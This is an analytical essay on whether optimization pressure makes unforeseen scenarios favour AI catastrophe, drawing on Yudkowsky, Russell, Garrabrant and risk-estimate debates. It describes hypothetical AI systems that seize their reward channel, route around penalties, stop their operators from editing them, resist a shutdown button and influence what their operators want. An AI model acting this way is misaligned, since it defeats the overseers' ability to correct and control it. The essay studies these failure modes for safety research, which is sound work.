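# Optimization Pressure as a Reason Unforeseen Developments Favor AI Failure

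## What the argument claims and what it assumes

People who estimate the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly do so by listing scenarios in which AI systems cause a catastrophe, or in which humanity comes through safely, and assigning a probability to each. No such list is complete, and hardly anyone claims otherwise. The argument from optimization pressure concerns whether the missing scenarios should make us more worried or less.

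Those who make the argument say that unforeseen developments should make us worry more about AI failure. An advanced AI system, they reason, would search through many courses of action, including ones its designers never considered, and choose whichever scored best on the objective they gave it. It would therefore not reach unforeseen situations merely by chance. If the best-scoring unforeseen options tend to harm people, what the designers failed to foresee is more dangerous than it looks. The argument has two well-known forms. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky bases his on the "security mindset" from computer security, the habit of asking how someone searching for flaws could make a design fail. The computer scientist Stuart Russell starts from what happens to the things an objective leaves out.

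### The missing items

The probabilities of a set of rival hypotheses must add up to one, which makes sense only if the set covers every possibility. Philosophers and statisticians therefore add a *catch-all hypothesis*, meaning "something not on my list". *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates the need for it with a food inspector who tests five dishes at a restaurant for Salmonella. She assumes that 1% of the dishes from a careful kitchen carry it and 20% of those from a careless one. All five tests come back positive, which favours the careless kitchen over the careful one by more than three million to one. But even a careless kitchen would produce that result only about once in 3,000 visits, so she thinks of a third possibility, that someone contaminated the test strips. If that is the true explanation, it was part of the catch-all until she thought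 of it.

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford thinks that scientists have usually failed to think of some theories that fit their evidence as well as the accepted one does. He sets out the case for these *unconceived alternatives* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. His evidence is historical. For example, the observations that supported Aristotle's mechanics also supported Newton's, which no Aristotelian had conceived. Stanford grants that history offers only fallible support, and he has many critics. Still, the worry applies wherever people reason by elimination, which Ruhmkorff's *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* describes as ruling out the available theories until one remains. A safety team reasons this way when it tests for every failure it can think of, finds none and calls the system safe.

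It is harder to say how much probability the catch-all should get. In remarks reprinted on a blog as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician George Barnard thought "something else" could be listed as a hypothesis as long as one could honestly call it improbable. Few people could honestly say that about advanced AI. The philosopher Abner Shimony preferred not to give the catch-all a number. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines rival theories to estimate whether AI systems are conscious, describes the same problem with reserving some credence for an unknown theory, because it is unclear what probability that theory should have or what it would predict. The lack of predictions matters most here, because a hypothesis that predicts nothing favors neither good outcomes nor bad ones.

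Whether the gap makes an estimate too high or too low can depend on how the estimate is structured. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) considers four stories in which humanity survives. Technical obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If neither happens, extremely powerful systems might turn out to share human values, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The paper calculates the probability of catastrophe by multiplying the estimated chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance were one half (an invented figure), the product would be about 6%.

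Leonard Dung, a philosopher at the Ruhr University Bochum, objected that the 6% figure is too high if any survival story is missing from the list. He describes a future in which many superhuman systems, perhaps all of them indifferent to human goals, keep one another in check. If that story has a 20% chance of holding once the other four have failed, the figure falls to about 5%. The traditional method adds up the ways in which AI might destroy us, so a missing story makes its total too low. Dung also rejects adding a catch-all survival story, because nobody can estimate the probability of a story without some idea of what is in it. He recommends using the survival stories for an upper bound and the traditional method for a lower one.

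In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne conceded that their estimate was an upper bound but doubted that it was far too high. They compared it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. One can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and the friend will rarely stay away for any other reason. That seems right about parties but much less so about systems that outperform people at everything, since nobody has seen even one such case, let alone enough to learn the usual causes.

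The economist Tyler Cowen gives a reason to think unforeseen developments are mostly harmless. He argues that destroying is easier than creating, so stories of ruin are easier to tell, and people who reason about the future from a blank slate grow gloomier the longer they do it. He adds that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes this passage in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) and replies that not knowing what will happen is no reason to be calm. If a hundred-mile-long alien ship approached Earth, one could list a hundred things its crew might want, and killing everyone would be only one of them, but that would not make the danger 1%. Past cases do not settle the odds either, because the rate depends on which cases are counted. About a hundred major inventions have not killed humanity, which suggests a rate near zero, but by Alexander's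 count a cleverer species in the human line has wiped out its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a rate near 100%.

Alexander's reply also counts against the pessimist, because complete ignorance is no reason for alarm and does not even determine a probability. Alexander would assign 50% to a statement he knew nothing about. But assigning 50% to each of four survival stories gives a 6% chance of catastrophe, since all four would have to fail. *What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) argues that indifference supports a higher figure than it first appears to, because of how the layers of such a model depend on one another. Anyone who argues that unknown developments favor one side therefore needs a further claim about them. Cowen claims that people find ruin easier to describe, which would leave many benign futures off the list. The argument from optimization pressure is a claim about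 which unlisted futures a search would pick out, and both claims could be true.

### Proxies and pressure

Suppose a delivery company buys a program to choose its drivers' routes. The company wants the parcels to arrive and the drivers to get home. A route's *true value* is how good its outcome is by the standards of the people the system is meant to serve. No program can compute that directly, so the engineers have it minimize something it can compute, minutes on the road. Minutes on the road are the program's *objective*, the quantity by which it ranks its options. They are also a *proxy*, an objective that stands in imperfectly for what people want. The program is an *optimizer*, meaning anything that searches among options and selects those that score best on some objective. An optimizer doesn't need intentions, so natural selection also counts as one.

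*Optimization pressure* is how strongly the selection favours high-scoring options. A program that compares two routes and takes the quicker exerts little of it, and one that compares a million exerts a great deal. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, suggested a scale. Count the options that score at least as well as the one the optimizer reached, divide by the number of all options, and take the logarithm to base 2 of the reciprocal:

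bits of selection = log₂ (all options ÷ options at least as good)

If the map has 1,024 routes and the program finds the quickest, that is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, of optimization. Finding any route in the quickest quarter would be 2 bits. Each extra bit halves the size of the target, so finding the best of a million options is about 20 bits and the best of a billion is about 30.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) states that such measures assume a ranking of outcomes and a default, meaning some view of what would happen without the optimizer. If a dispatcher had already struck out the 1,000 slowest routes, the program's choice among the remaining 24 would count for fewer than 5 bits, even though the van would take the same route. One reader of Yudkowsky's post also distinguished power, which is visible in the result, from pressure, which is the effort put into the search. A program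 that guesses the quickest route at once and a program that checks all 1,024 both earn 10 bits. Bits also don't measure stakes, since choosing the best of 1,024 paint colours is 10 bits as well. The number of options compared is still a useful gauge for comparing weaker with stronger selection on one task.

Optimization pressure matters because it can make proxies unreliable. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *Goodhart's law*, in its general form, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once it is optimized. To see why, suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error. Picking the highest score favors options with large positive errors as well as options with high value, and the score alone doesn't show which kind was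 picked. The errors may hardly matter under light pressure but can decide the choice under heavy pressure.

In the delivery van example, the town ploughs a road across the frozen lake each winter, and the map lists it all year because nobody at the software company thought about April, when the ice is thin. The April crossing is an *unforeseen state*, a situation or course of action that the designers did not consider when they built or checked the system. Of the 1,024 routes, only this one is unsafe, so a driver who picked routes at random would have an accident on about one April morning in 1,024. *Average-case reliability*, how often things go well across the options as they happen to come up, is therefore 99.9%. *Worst-case reliability* is how things go on the option the system handles worst, which here means a van falling through the ice. The program picks the lake road every April morning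 because it is the fastest route, so without any intent to harm the drivers, it turns a flaw that was negligible on average into one that affects every trip.

But the story came out that way only because the dangerous route was also the quickest. If the danger were on a slow mountain track with a washed-out bridge, the program would avoid it more reliably than the random driver would. If the road authority had opened a tunnel last week, which the engineers also did not foresee, the program would take it once it was on the map, and the delivery would arrive early. Selection amplifies whatever goes along with a high score, and the argument needs separate support for the claim that this is mostly harmful.

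### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. There are states that the designers did not consider.
2. A strong optimizer selects over all the states it can reach, including those.
3. The unconsidered states that score highly are mostly bad for people.
4. Nobody corrects the result in time.

If all four assumptions hold, the unforeseen part of the future is more dangerous than a random sample of the future, and anyone who left it out of their estimate of the risk of AI failure should raise that estimate.

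Both sides agree that there are unconsidered states, and Cowen insists on it as firmly as Alexander does. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but in the online *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they say that their own extinction scenario "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go many other ways. History also supports the premise, since an expert listing threats to humanity in 1930 would have named war and pandemics but not the atomic bomb. The dispute is over the other three premises.

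The claim that a strong optimizer selects over everything within reach depends on two assumptions. The first is that advanced AI systems will be strong optimizers, rather than systems that mostly repeat the kinds of behaviour their training rewarded. The second is that their search will extend to unusual options, as the route program's search extended to the lake. The machine learning researcher Quintin Pope, in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), doubts that computer security is a good model for any of this. He compares training an AI system to raising a child, which people manage without a security mindset, and notes that a system in training does not face adversaries to the extent a computer network does.

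The premise about high-scoring states depends almost entirely on the word "mostly". The thin ice and the tunnel were both unforeseen and quick, but only the ice was dangerous. Expecting harm in general therefore requires a reason to think that options like the tunnel are rare at the very top of the ranking. Russell tries to give one with his point about neglected variables.

The last premise, that no one corrects the problem in time, is the least mathematical of the four. A driver who sees water on the ice will turn back and call the office, and by the afternoon the lake road will be removed from the map. The argument ends in catastrophe only if no one notices the problem, the harm is complete before anyone can act, or the system can prevent the correction. A review in *Lawfare* of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions it considers open: how hard it is to align AI systems with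 human wishes, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The first bears on whether high scores coincide with harm, and the other two are about correction.

The premises are also narrower than the question that prompted them, because they cover only states that an AI system could reach and choose. The catch-all includes many other developments, such as an unexpected obstacle to further progress in AI, a treaty that no one now thinks possible, or a war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI. These could happen without an optimizer of the kind the argument describes selecting them, so the argument gives no reason to expect them to turn out badly. Some of them would be survival stories that Cappelen and colleagues left out.

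The premises also depend on one another. A system that searches more widely reaches more states that its designers did not consider. If it is also more capable in other ways, it may act faster than people can respond, which makes correction harder. But the people correcting it can use strong optimizers too. Multiplying the probabilities of the four premises as if they were independent would therefore give the wrong odds, though it is not obvious whether they would be too high or too low.

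## The case that a strong optimizer searches where designers did not look

The second premise, that a strong search reaches states the designers never considered, is most familiar from computer security. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, illustrates the way of thinking this calls for with SmartWater, a liquid that carries an identifier for a particular owner. Owners are meant to paint it on their valuables as proof of ownership. Schneier thought a better idea was to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reprints the remark along with a story about a toy ant farm that came with a card to send off for the ants. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company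 would send live ants to anyone he named.

Schneier contrasts this habit, the security mindset, with ordinary engineering, which focuses on making things work. Yudkowsky thinks that people who build advanced AI need something similar. *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that hosts much of his writing, explains why. An advanced AI system may settle on an option its designers never considered, so they have to look for strange high-scoring options themselves, as Schneier did with the liquid. The system may also be better at finding such options than they are.

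### Bridges and ciphers

An engineer building a bridge needs to find one design that stands up, while a cryptographer needs a cipher that defeats every attack an opponent can come up with. Arbital uses the language of logic as a metaphor for this difference. The engineer claims that "there is a design that works", and the cryptographer claims that "there is a design such that, for every attack, the attack fails". The second claim is harder to achieve and harder to confirm. Even after a thousand attacks on a cipher have failed, the next may succeed, so cryptographers presume that a new scheme is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack.

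Bridges and ciphers both have to survive whatever they will actually meet, but wind and traffic do not search for a bridge's weakest joint. If only one rare combination of gusts would bring a bridge down, it will probably stand for a century, whereas an attacker who learned of a comparable weakness in a cipher could use it the same day. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) applies this to AI with the example of a badly made bridge that looks for its own weak points and hides them until it can collapse all at once.

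Designers are often poor at imagining such a search. Philip Zimmermann, who created the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher in college that he believed even government agencies could not crack. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a simple homework exercise. According to Arbital, the inventor in such cases pictures an opponent who sees random-looking text and gives up.

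Another example on the same page concerns a machine that will perform some dangerous action if it receives the right 20-character password. Its builder has proved mathematically that it never replies anything except "Yep" or "Nope", and has locked it in a fortress with a single network cable. A cryptographer would still expect to extract the password. The machine compares a guess with the stored password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes very slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. An attacker can try every possible first character many times, keep the one with the slowest replies, and move on to the second. If the password used only lower-case letters, a blind guesser would face 26²⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁸, possible passwords, but the attacker would need to compare only 20 × 26, or 520, beginnings. The builder's proof was correct but covered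 only the content of the replies, not their timing. In 2003, researchers demonstrated a more complicated timing attack on encrypted web servers.

Yudkowsky advises relying on fewer assumptions and not counting on foreseeing every attack. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a programmer who fears that thieves will read a password file encrypts it and hides the key. She could encrypt that key with a second hidden key, and so on up to seven, but the extra keys add little because a thief who can read the disk directly has probably got past all of them. A better solution is to store only a hash of each password, a scrambled form that lets the computer check a password without storing the password itself. Then it matters much less whether anyone can read the file.

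The dialogue also quotes an account of a real failure. Companies used to send emails with the return address donotreply@donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and began to receive the replies, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have avoided this by working out what might arrive at that address, which takes cleverness, or by refusing on principle to use an address they did not control.

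### Selection without an enemy

None of this would carry over to AI if the trouble came only from human malice, but Yudkowsky denies that malice is the only source. When a character in the dialogue suggests that security is hard because the programmer faces a cleverer opponent, the expert replies, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part."

She illustrates this with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. The chance that a random input is one of them is about 10⁻²³⁰⁰. A computer that tried a billion random inputs every second for the entire age of the universe would test fewer than 10²⁷ and almost certainly miss them all. Someone who understands the program might find one by studying it. She adds that if no such input exists, it doesn't matter how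 clever the attacker is.

In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel he published a day later, Yudkowsky extends the point to any complex system under strong "external or internal optimization pressures". In the dialogue, a start-up wants to send out drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries, and plans to think about security once it has a working prototype. Its engineers will fix the bugs that happen often, because those turn up in testing, but the rare ones will remain until something selects for them. In a comment on the dialogue, someone who had worked for a firm that advised banks on identity theft objected that companies live comfortably with imperfect security, since fraud costs them a tiny fraction of their budgets. The objection is fair for banks, which can refund a customer, but it works for AI only if the damage is similarly limited. That is the question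 raised by the fourth premise, that nobody corrects the result in time.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant makes the argument without an adversary in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018). If you draw a million random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance that one picked blindly exceeds 4 is about 0.003%. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4.) The largest of the million will almost certainly exceed 4, because on average about 32 of them do. The search does not target rare events, but it makes this one nearly certain because it goes along with a high score.

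Another of Garrabrant's examples shows how much a small error in the objective can matter. A program draws numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the winner is about as likely to lie near 0 as near 1. With a million draws, it will almost certainly lie near 1, because a number near 0 can be at most 0.499 away, and about 2,000 of the million numbers will be above 0.998 and therefore further away than that. If the target changes to 0.501, the result hardly changes with ten draws, but with a million the winner will almost certainly lie near 0. Garrabrant concludes that strong optimization calls for something close to a mathematician's precision, where a scientist might be content with 99.99%. He wants a deep formal understanding of how such systems work, but he does not demand certainty that they are safe, which he calls an impossibly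 high standard.

Garrabrant begins with a puzzle that also shows a limit of the argument. The number 82,000 consists entirely of 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. When he wrote, nobody knew whether any number above 1 does so in base 6 as well, but a rough probability estimate indicated that none does, and a search up to 2,000 digits had found none. He would rather bet the world that no such number exists than accept a 1% risk of destroying the world. One reader complained that this example points the other way from the rest of the post, because no superintelligence can find a number that does not exist. The complaint is correct, and it agrees with what Yudkowsky's expert says about a program without flaws. Search can only find flaws that already exist, although a system that acts in the world can bring about situations in which a harmless flaw starts to matter.

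Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author and MIRI's executive director at the time, drew the same comparison in a 2017 talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. He likened AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their operators want, to computer security because in both cases a system has to hold up under an intelligent search for loopholes. The comparison doesn't require the AI system to bear anyone ill will.

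### A thousand options

A small example shows how quickly selection changes the odds. Suppose a system can choose among 1,000 options and its designers have checked 995 of them. The five they never considered score highest on the proxy but are worthless to the people the system serves. A system that picks at random chooses a worthless option 0.5% of the time. If it instead draws *n* options at random, allowing repeats, and takes the one with the best score, it chooses a worthless option whenever the draws include any of the five. The probability of that is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

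The second column of the table below gives the result. The next two columns show what would happen if the five worthless options had ordinary scores or the lowest scores.

| Random draws compared | Chance of a worthless pick if the five score highest | If their scores are unrelated to their being worthless | If they score lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.5% | practically 0 |
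| 100 | 39% | 0.5% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.5% | practically 0 |

The argument therefore depends mainly on the assumption that *the top-scoring unchecked options are the bad ones*. Overlooking five options doesn't matter much by itself, and neither does the strength of the search. If the five were excellent, like the new tunnel in the delivery example, the 99% would be the chance of a pleasant surprise. If only one of the five were worthless, and we didn't know where it ranked among them, the risk at 1,000 draws would be about 20%.

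When the assumption holds, testing may give little warning. Suppose the 995 checked options behave as the designers hoped, with true value rising evenly with the score from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random pick is then worth about 0.50 on average. The best of ten draws is worth about 0.86, even allowing for the occasional worthless pick. The best of 100 is worth about 0.60, and the best of 1,000 less than 0.01. A company that tested the system at ten draws would see a large improvement over chance and might reasonably pay for more computing power. Arbital calls this the "valley of dangerous complacency", in which a system works often enough that people stop watching it. Its example is a robotic car that almost always steers perfectly but sometimes heads off a cliff.

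### The best option nobody thought of

Yudkowsky's best-known example of an optimizer finding a plan its designers overlooked is AIXI, a mathematical model of a general-purpose agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI receives a numerical reward through a sensor and chooses whatever actions it predicts will bring the most reward. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the signal and use it as a trainer uses treats, so that AIXI would learn to do what they wanted. According to Arbital, Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get the most reward by seizing control of the signal, keeping it at its maximum, and making sure that nobody could ever interfere.

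AIXI would not be malfunctioning if it seized its reward channel. Its objective is to maximize the number that comes through its sensor, and pleasing the programmers is only one way to raise that number. The programmers had considered the ways AIXI could earn a button press from them, but not that it could raise the number without them. Hutter had specified the design exactly, so no one could answer that he had meant something else. But nobody can run AIXI, since it would need unlimited computation. The case shows what a perfect reward maximizer would prefer if it could seize the channel, but not whether AI systems that people actually train would prefer the same thing.

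Yudkowsky's general term for this pattern is an *unforeseen maximum*. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, the problem arises in three steps:

1. A programmer considers some set of policies and works out which of them would score highest on a proposed objective U.
2. That policy also looks good by the programmer's own standards, V, so the programmer concludes that it would be a good idea to build an AI system that maximizes U.
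3. The system searches a larger set of policies. It contains the one the programmer liked, but also another that scores higher on U and is much worse by V.

The simplest example is an AI system whose objective is to produce smiles. The programmer expects it to make people happy, but it could produce far more smiles by turning all the matter it can reach into tiny molecular smiley faces.

A less cartoonish example comes from a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. He proposed that an AI system should maximize its gains in compressing the data from its senses, that is, how much more compactly it learns to describe them. He expected it to make art and to do science, which finds simple laws behind messy observations. In the question session, Yudkowsky suggested a way to score higher. The system could build a device that encrypts a long string of zeros with a secret key and later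 reveals the key. Until then the string looks like random noise and can't be compressed, but once the key is known, a few symbols describe all of it. The system could repeat this indefinitely, with much larger compression gains than science offers. Schmidhuber had a precise objective and was still wrong about what would maximize it.

Two or three examples from people who were looking for failures can't establish how common such maxima are, but Arbital gives two general reasons to expect them. One is psychological. When people ask how an AI system might produce smiles, they tend to think of ways they would like, so the options they overlook include a disproportionate share of the bad ones. This is plausible, but it shows only that the overlooked options are worse on average than the ones people thought of, and it is little evidence about the few with the highest scores. People also build strong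 optimizers hoping to find good options nobody had considered, which would make no sense if every overlooked option were bad.

The other reason is that, as Yudkowsky holds, what people care about is complicated, and good outcomes occupy a narrow peak among all those a superintelligent system could bring about. If so, any simple objective will almost always have its maximum somewhere else. Arbital compares expecting otherwise to hoping that a 1,000-byte program will reproduce the text of *Hamlet*. This would justify the assumption in the thousand-option example, and it is the part of the case that needs the most defending. It is strongest against short, hand-written objectives such as smiles or compression. An objective learned from large amounts of human judgment is not short, so the *Hamlet* comparison doesn't apply to it in the same way. Arbital's answer is that a complicated learned objective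 is no reason to relax, because its maximum could still be somewhere nobody foresaw.

### Why patches may not hold

An obvious response is to fix each problem as it appears. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* quotes a debate in which the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that designers would have to be rather incompetent not to have a way to add new terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behavior turns up.

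Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how this could go wrong for a hypothetical AI system whose objective is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for administering heroin. It switches to cocaine, and they penalize every drug on the prohibited list. It starts researching a new drug that isn't on the list. They penalize giving people psychoactive drugs by force, and it plans to build a separate machine to do the job, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers block each of these plans, and the system goes back to helping with the garbage. Eventually it becomes capable enough to prevent further edits, and it notices that it could alter people's brains directly.

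In each round, the objective's best option is some X that the programmers dislike. They add a penalty that excludes X, and the new best option is often a close neighbor that the penalty doesn't cover, because whatever made X score well usually applies to its neighbors too. In the thousand-option example, penalizing the highest-scoring of the five worthless options would promote the next one, and five patches would be enough. In the real world nobody has a list of the options, so the programmers can't tell how many bad ones remain after each patch.

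Arbital gives three conditions for the problem to arise. First, the system has to be searching for anything that achieves some result, so that when one route is closed it finds another. Second, the domain has to be too complex for anyone to describe every close alternative to the banned option. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, you can forbid the center square and be sure that no other square is equivalent to it. Third, the programmers must lack a complete statement of what they want. Chess programs do not need endless patches, even though no one could list all the good moves, because checkmate is exactly defined.

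In *Security Mindset*, a security professional who has tested computer systems since 2000 describes a client he checked every year for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets attackers run their own code in other people's browsers. After each report, the client wrote a more complicated filter against the particular attack he had used, and the next year he got in with a slightly different one. The proper fix was to change how the site encoded its output, which would have worked whatever the text of the attack. Even so, he recommends keeping lists of known attacks, because the software industry needed many examples before it understood what a proper fix looked like. His experience therefore gives some support to both sides, since patching kept failing but helped people find the solution, and the website survived. He worries that with AI there may not be a series of survivable failures to learn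 from.

*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* similarly replies to LeCun that if a system only makes mistakes by accident, its operators can notice a problem and correct it. If a powerful optimizer is exploiting the flaw, they may not notice until the optimizer is inside their system and working against them. One commenter on Arbital's page argued instead that nobody sensible would build a system to maximize some simple quantity with a list of exceptions, because the design is so plainly hopeless. He and Yudkowsky agreed about how such a system would behave but disagreed about whether advanced AI will resemble it.

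### Systems that do not search for harm

Yudkowsky himself limits the comparison with security. A cipher will always have enemies, but developers make the AI system themselves, and he writes on Arbital that "if everything goes right the AI should not be an adversary", though he adds that this is a large "if". Critics such as the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubt that the analogy with an attacker fits even a wrongly trained system.

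Yudkowsky therefore thinks good design should avoid creating an opponent at all. He thinks no security measure would be reliable against an opponent far more intelligent than people, and nobody could know whether one was. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that AI systems should be designed so that they never come into conflict with their human operators. If a system has an off-switch, its designers should first work out how to build a system that accepts the switch, and only then how to guard it. Nuclear power plants have a concrete shell in case the core melts down, but no operator plans to have a meltdown because the shell will hold.

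Developers who let a system search for ways to escape, and rely on its not finding any, are betting that they have thought of every escape route. The builder of the password machine lost the same bet. Yudkowsky recommends never running a search that would hurt people if it succeeded. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* gives two ways to do this in any domain. Either the system's goals there are good enough that people would be happy for its search to succeed, or the system does not search there. A related test is whether the system would harm people if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. If it would, only its lack of ability is keeping them safe.

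Several proposals try to weaken or narrow the search. *Whitelisting* allows a system to use only approved options, rather than any option that isn't forbidden. In the thousand-option example, a system limited to the 995 checked options could never choose one of the five worthless ones, but it also could not have used a new tunnel. *Mild optimization* means stopping short of the maximum. If the system stopped at the best of ten draws, the risk of choosing a worthless option would be 4.9% instead of 99%, and under the assumptions above the average result would also be better. Arbital does not consider mild optimization sufficient by itself, because an option that scores fairly well on the proxy can still be bad.

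Yudkowsky applied the whitelisting idea to the speed of AI progress in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. He had suggested monitoring an AI system in case it improved itself rapidly overnight, and someone replied that this seemed unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that it shouldn't be a programmer's job to guess. He said the system should halt after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person to approve it, so that the design would be safe whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond. As with the donotreply address, this removes an assumption without anyone having to work out how likely it is to be false.

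Arbital calls the question of how to put the non-adversarial principle into practice a major open problem. The difficulty is that a search for something people want tends to include searches they don't want. For example, a system built to fetch coffee can't do so once someone presses its shutdown button, so a sufficiently capable search for ways to get the coffee will include ways to stop anyone from pressing it. If the designers add a term that rewards the system for having a button, it will still have an incentive to keep anyone from pressing it. If they reward it for the button being pressed whenever its operators want that, it will have an incentive to influence what the operators want. They could try to build a system that never considers the button, but any accurate model of the world will tend to include it.

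## The case that optimizing some variables pushes the others to extremes

The thousand-option example goes wrong only because the top-scoring options that nobody checked are worthless. Stuart Russell gave a reason to expect something like that even without an attacker or an obscure loophole. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short essay for the website Edge, he considered a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them. He wrote that it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If one of those variables matters to people, they may hate the result. He compared this to King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold.

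In the delivery example, a full description of a trip would include the minutes on the road, the thickness of the ice, the wear on the van and much else, so *n* is large. The program scores only the minutes, so *k* is 1.

Russell has since repeated the argument and broadened it to cover objectives that are wrong as well as ones that leave something out. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks there is very little chance that anyone can state what people want both completely and correctly once a system is used outside the laboratory. In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he gave the example of a system that pursues the goal of preventing climate change by eliminating humans, who cause it.

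### How neglect turns into pressure

When a system damages a variable that its objective ignores, it does so because the two compete for resources, not because the objective rewards the damage itself. A factory manager whose bonus depends only on output has not been asked to neglect the clean-up, but her workers produce nothing while they clean, so she can keep raising her bonus by cutting cleaning time until none is left.

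Suppose the factory has 10 units of labor to divide among output, maintenance and clean-up, and its true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. Each extra unit in any one use adds less value than the unit before it. The factory starts with 2 units on output and 4 on each of the others. An optimizer that scores only output moves labor into output, taking equally from the other two.

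| Output | Maintenance | Clean-up | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5.41 |
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 5.48 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.40 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises true value. With *x* units of labor already in a use, a little more labor there adds true value at a rate of 1/(2√x). This rate starts at 0.35 for output and 0.25 for each of the other two uses, so the factory should produce more. At the even split, all three rates are 0.27 and no transfer helps. By the time output has 8 units, its rate has dropped to 0.18, while the rate for maintenance and clean-up has risen to 0.50. The optimizer keeps moving labor to output because each unit moved still raises its own score by one.

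True value rises by only 0.06 before it starts to fall. It is back at its starting level when output reaches about 4.8, and it ends 2.25 below that level. Nearly a fifth of the fall from the peak comes with the last tenth of a unit. A manager who judged the optimizer by its first few steps would see that output had risen and the town was slightly better off.

The harm in this example depends on the square roots, which make a factory with no maintenance and no clean-up a bad one, however much it produces. If true value were the sum of the three amounts, every split would be worth ten and the optimizer would do no harm. The mechanism explains why neglected variables get pushed to low values, but whether people lose by it depends on how much they need some of everything.

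### Variables that nothing pushes

The number of chess players in the next town is also missing from the factory's objective. It uses none of the factory's labor and doesn't affect output, so the optimizer leaves it unchanged. Omitting a variable from the objective is therefore not enough to push it to an extreme, and Russell claims only that this "often" happens.

Optimization can also improve a variable that the objective omits. Machines break down without maintenance, so suppose output depends on the labor spent running them multiplied by the labor spent maintaining them. Splitting ten units of labor equally gives the largest product, so maintenance rises from 4 units to 5 although it is not part of the objective. Clean-up, which does not increase output, still falls to zero.

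So the danger is greatest for things people value that compete with the objective for resources and do nothing to serve it. How many things fit that description depends on the system's reach. A scheduling program inside one factory cannot affect a chess club in the next town, but a system that could buy land and power there might well do so. Russell's essay gives a reason to expect powerful systems to reach that far. He thinks any sufficiently capable system will try to acquire physical and computing resources, and to keep itself in existence, in order to succeed at its task. Energy, land and materials go into nearly everything people care about. If he is right, fewer variables remain unlinked as systems become more capable, and the k-of-n argument gets stronger.

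### A theorem about unmentioned attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), by two of Russell's colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, models this pattern mathematically. It describes the world by a list of L attributes and assumes that people want more of each. A human can change the world only by giving instructions to a robot, and those instructions can mention only some of the attributes. The robot treats the instructions as a proxy for what the human wants and raises that proxy as far as it can. Resources are finite, and increasing any attribute always uses more of them. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

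Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle on some final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. The factory example shows how the proof works. Suppose the optimizer had settled on 9 units of output, 1 of maintenance and none of clean-up. It could take a little labor from maintenance without lowering its score, then put that labor into output and score higher, so this could not be a final state. The same reasoning rules out any final state in which an unmentioned attribute could still be reduced.

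That proof depends mostly on one assumption, that increasing any attribute always uses resources. This ties every attribute to every other, which excludes both the chess players and the maintenance that recovers the resources it uses. The theorem also requires a proxy that always rewards more of the attributes it measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad.

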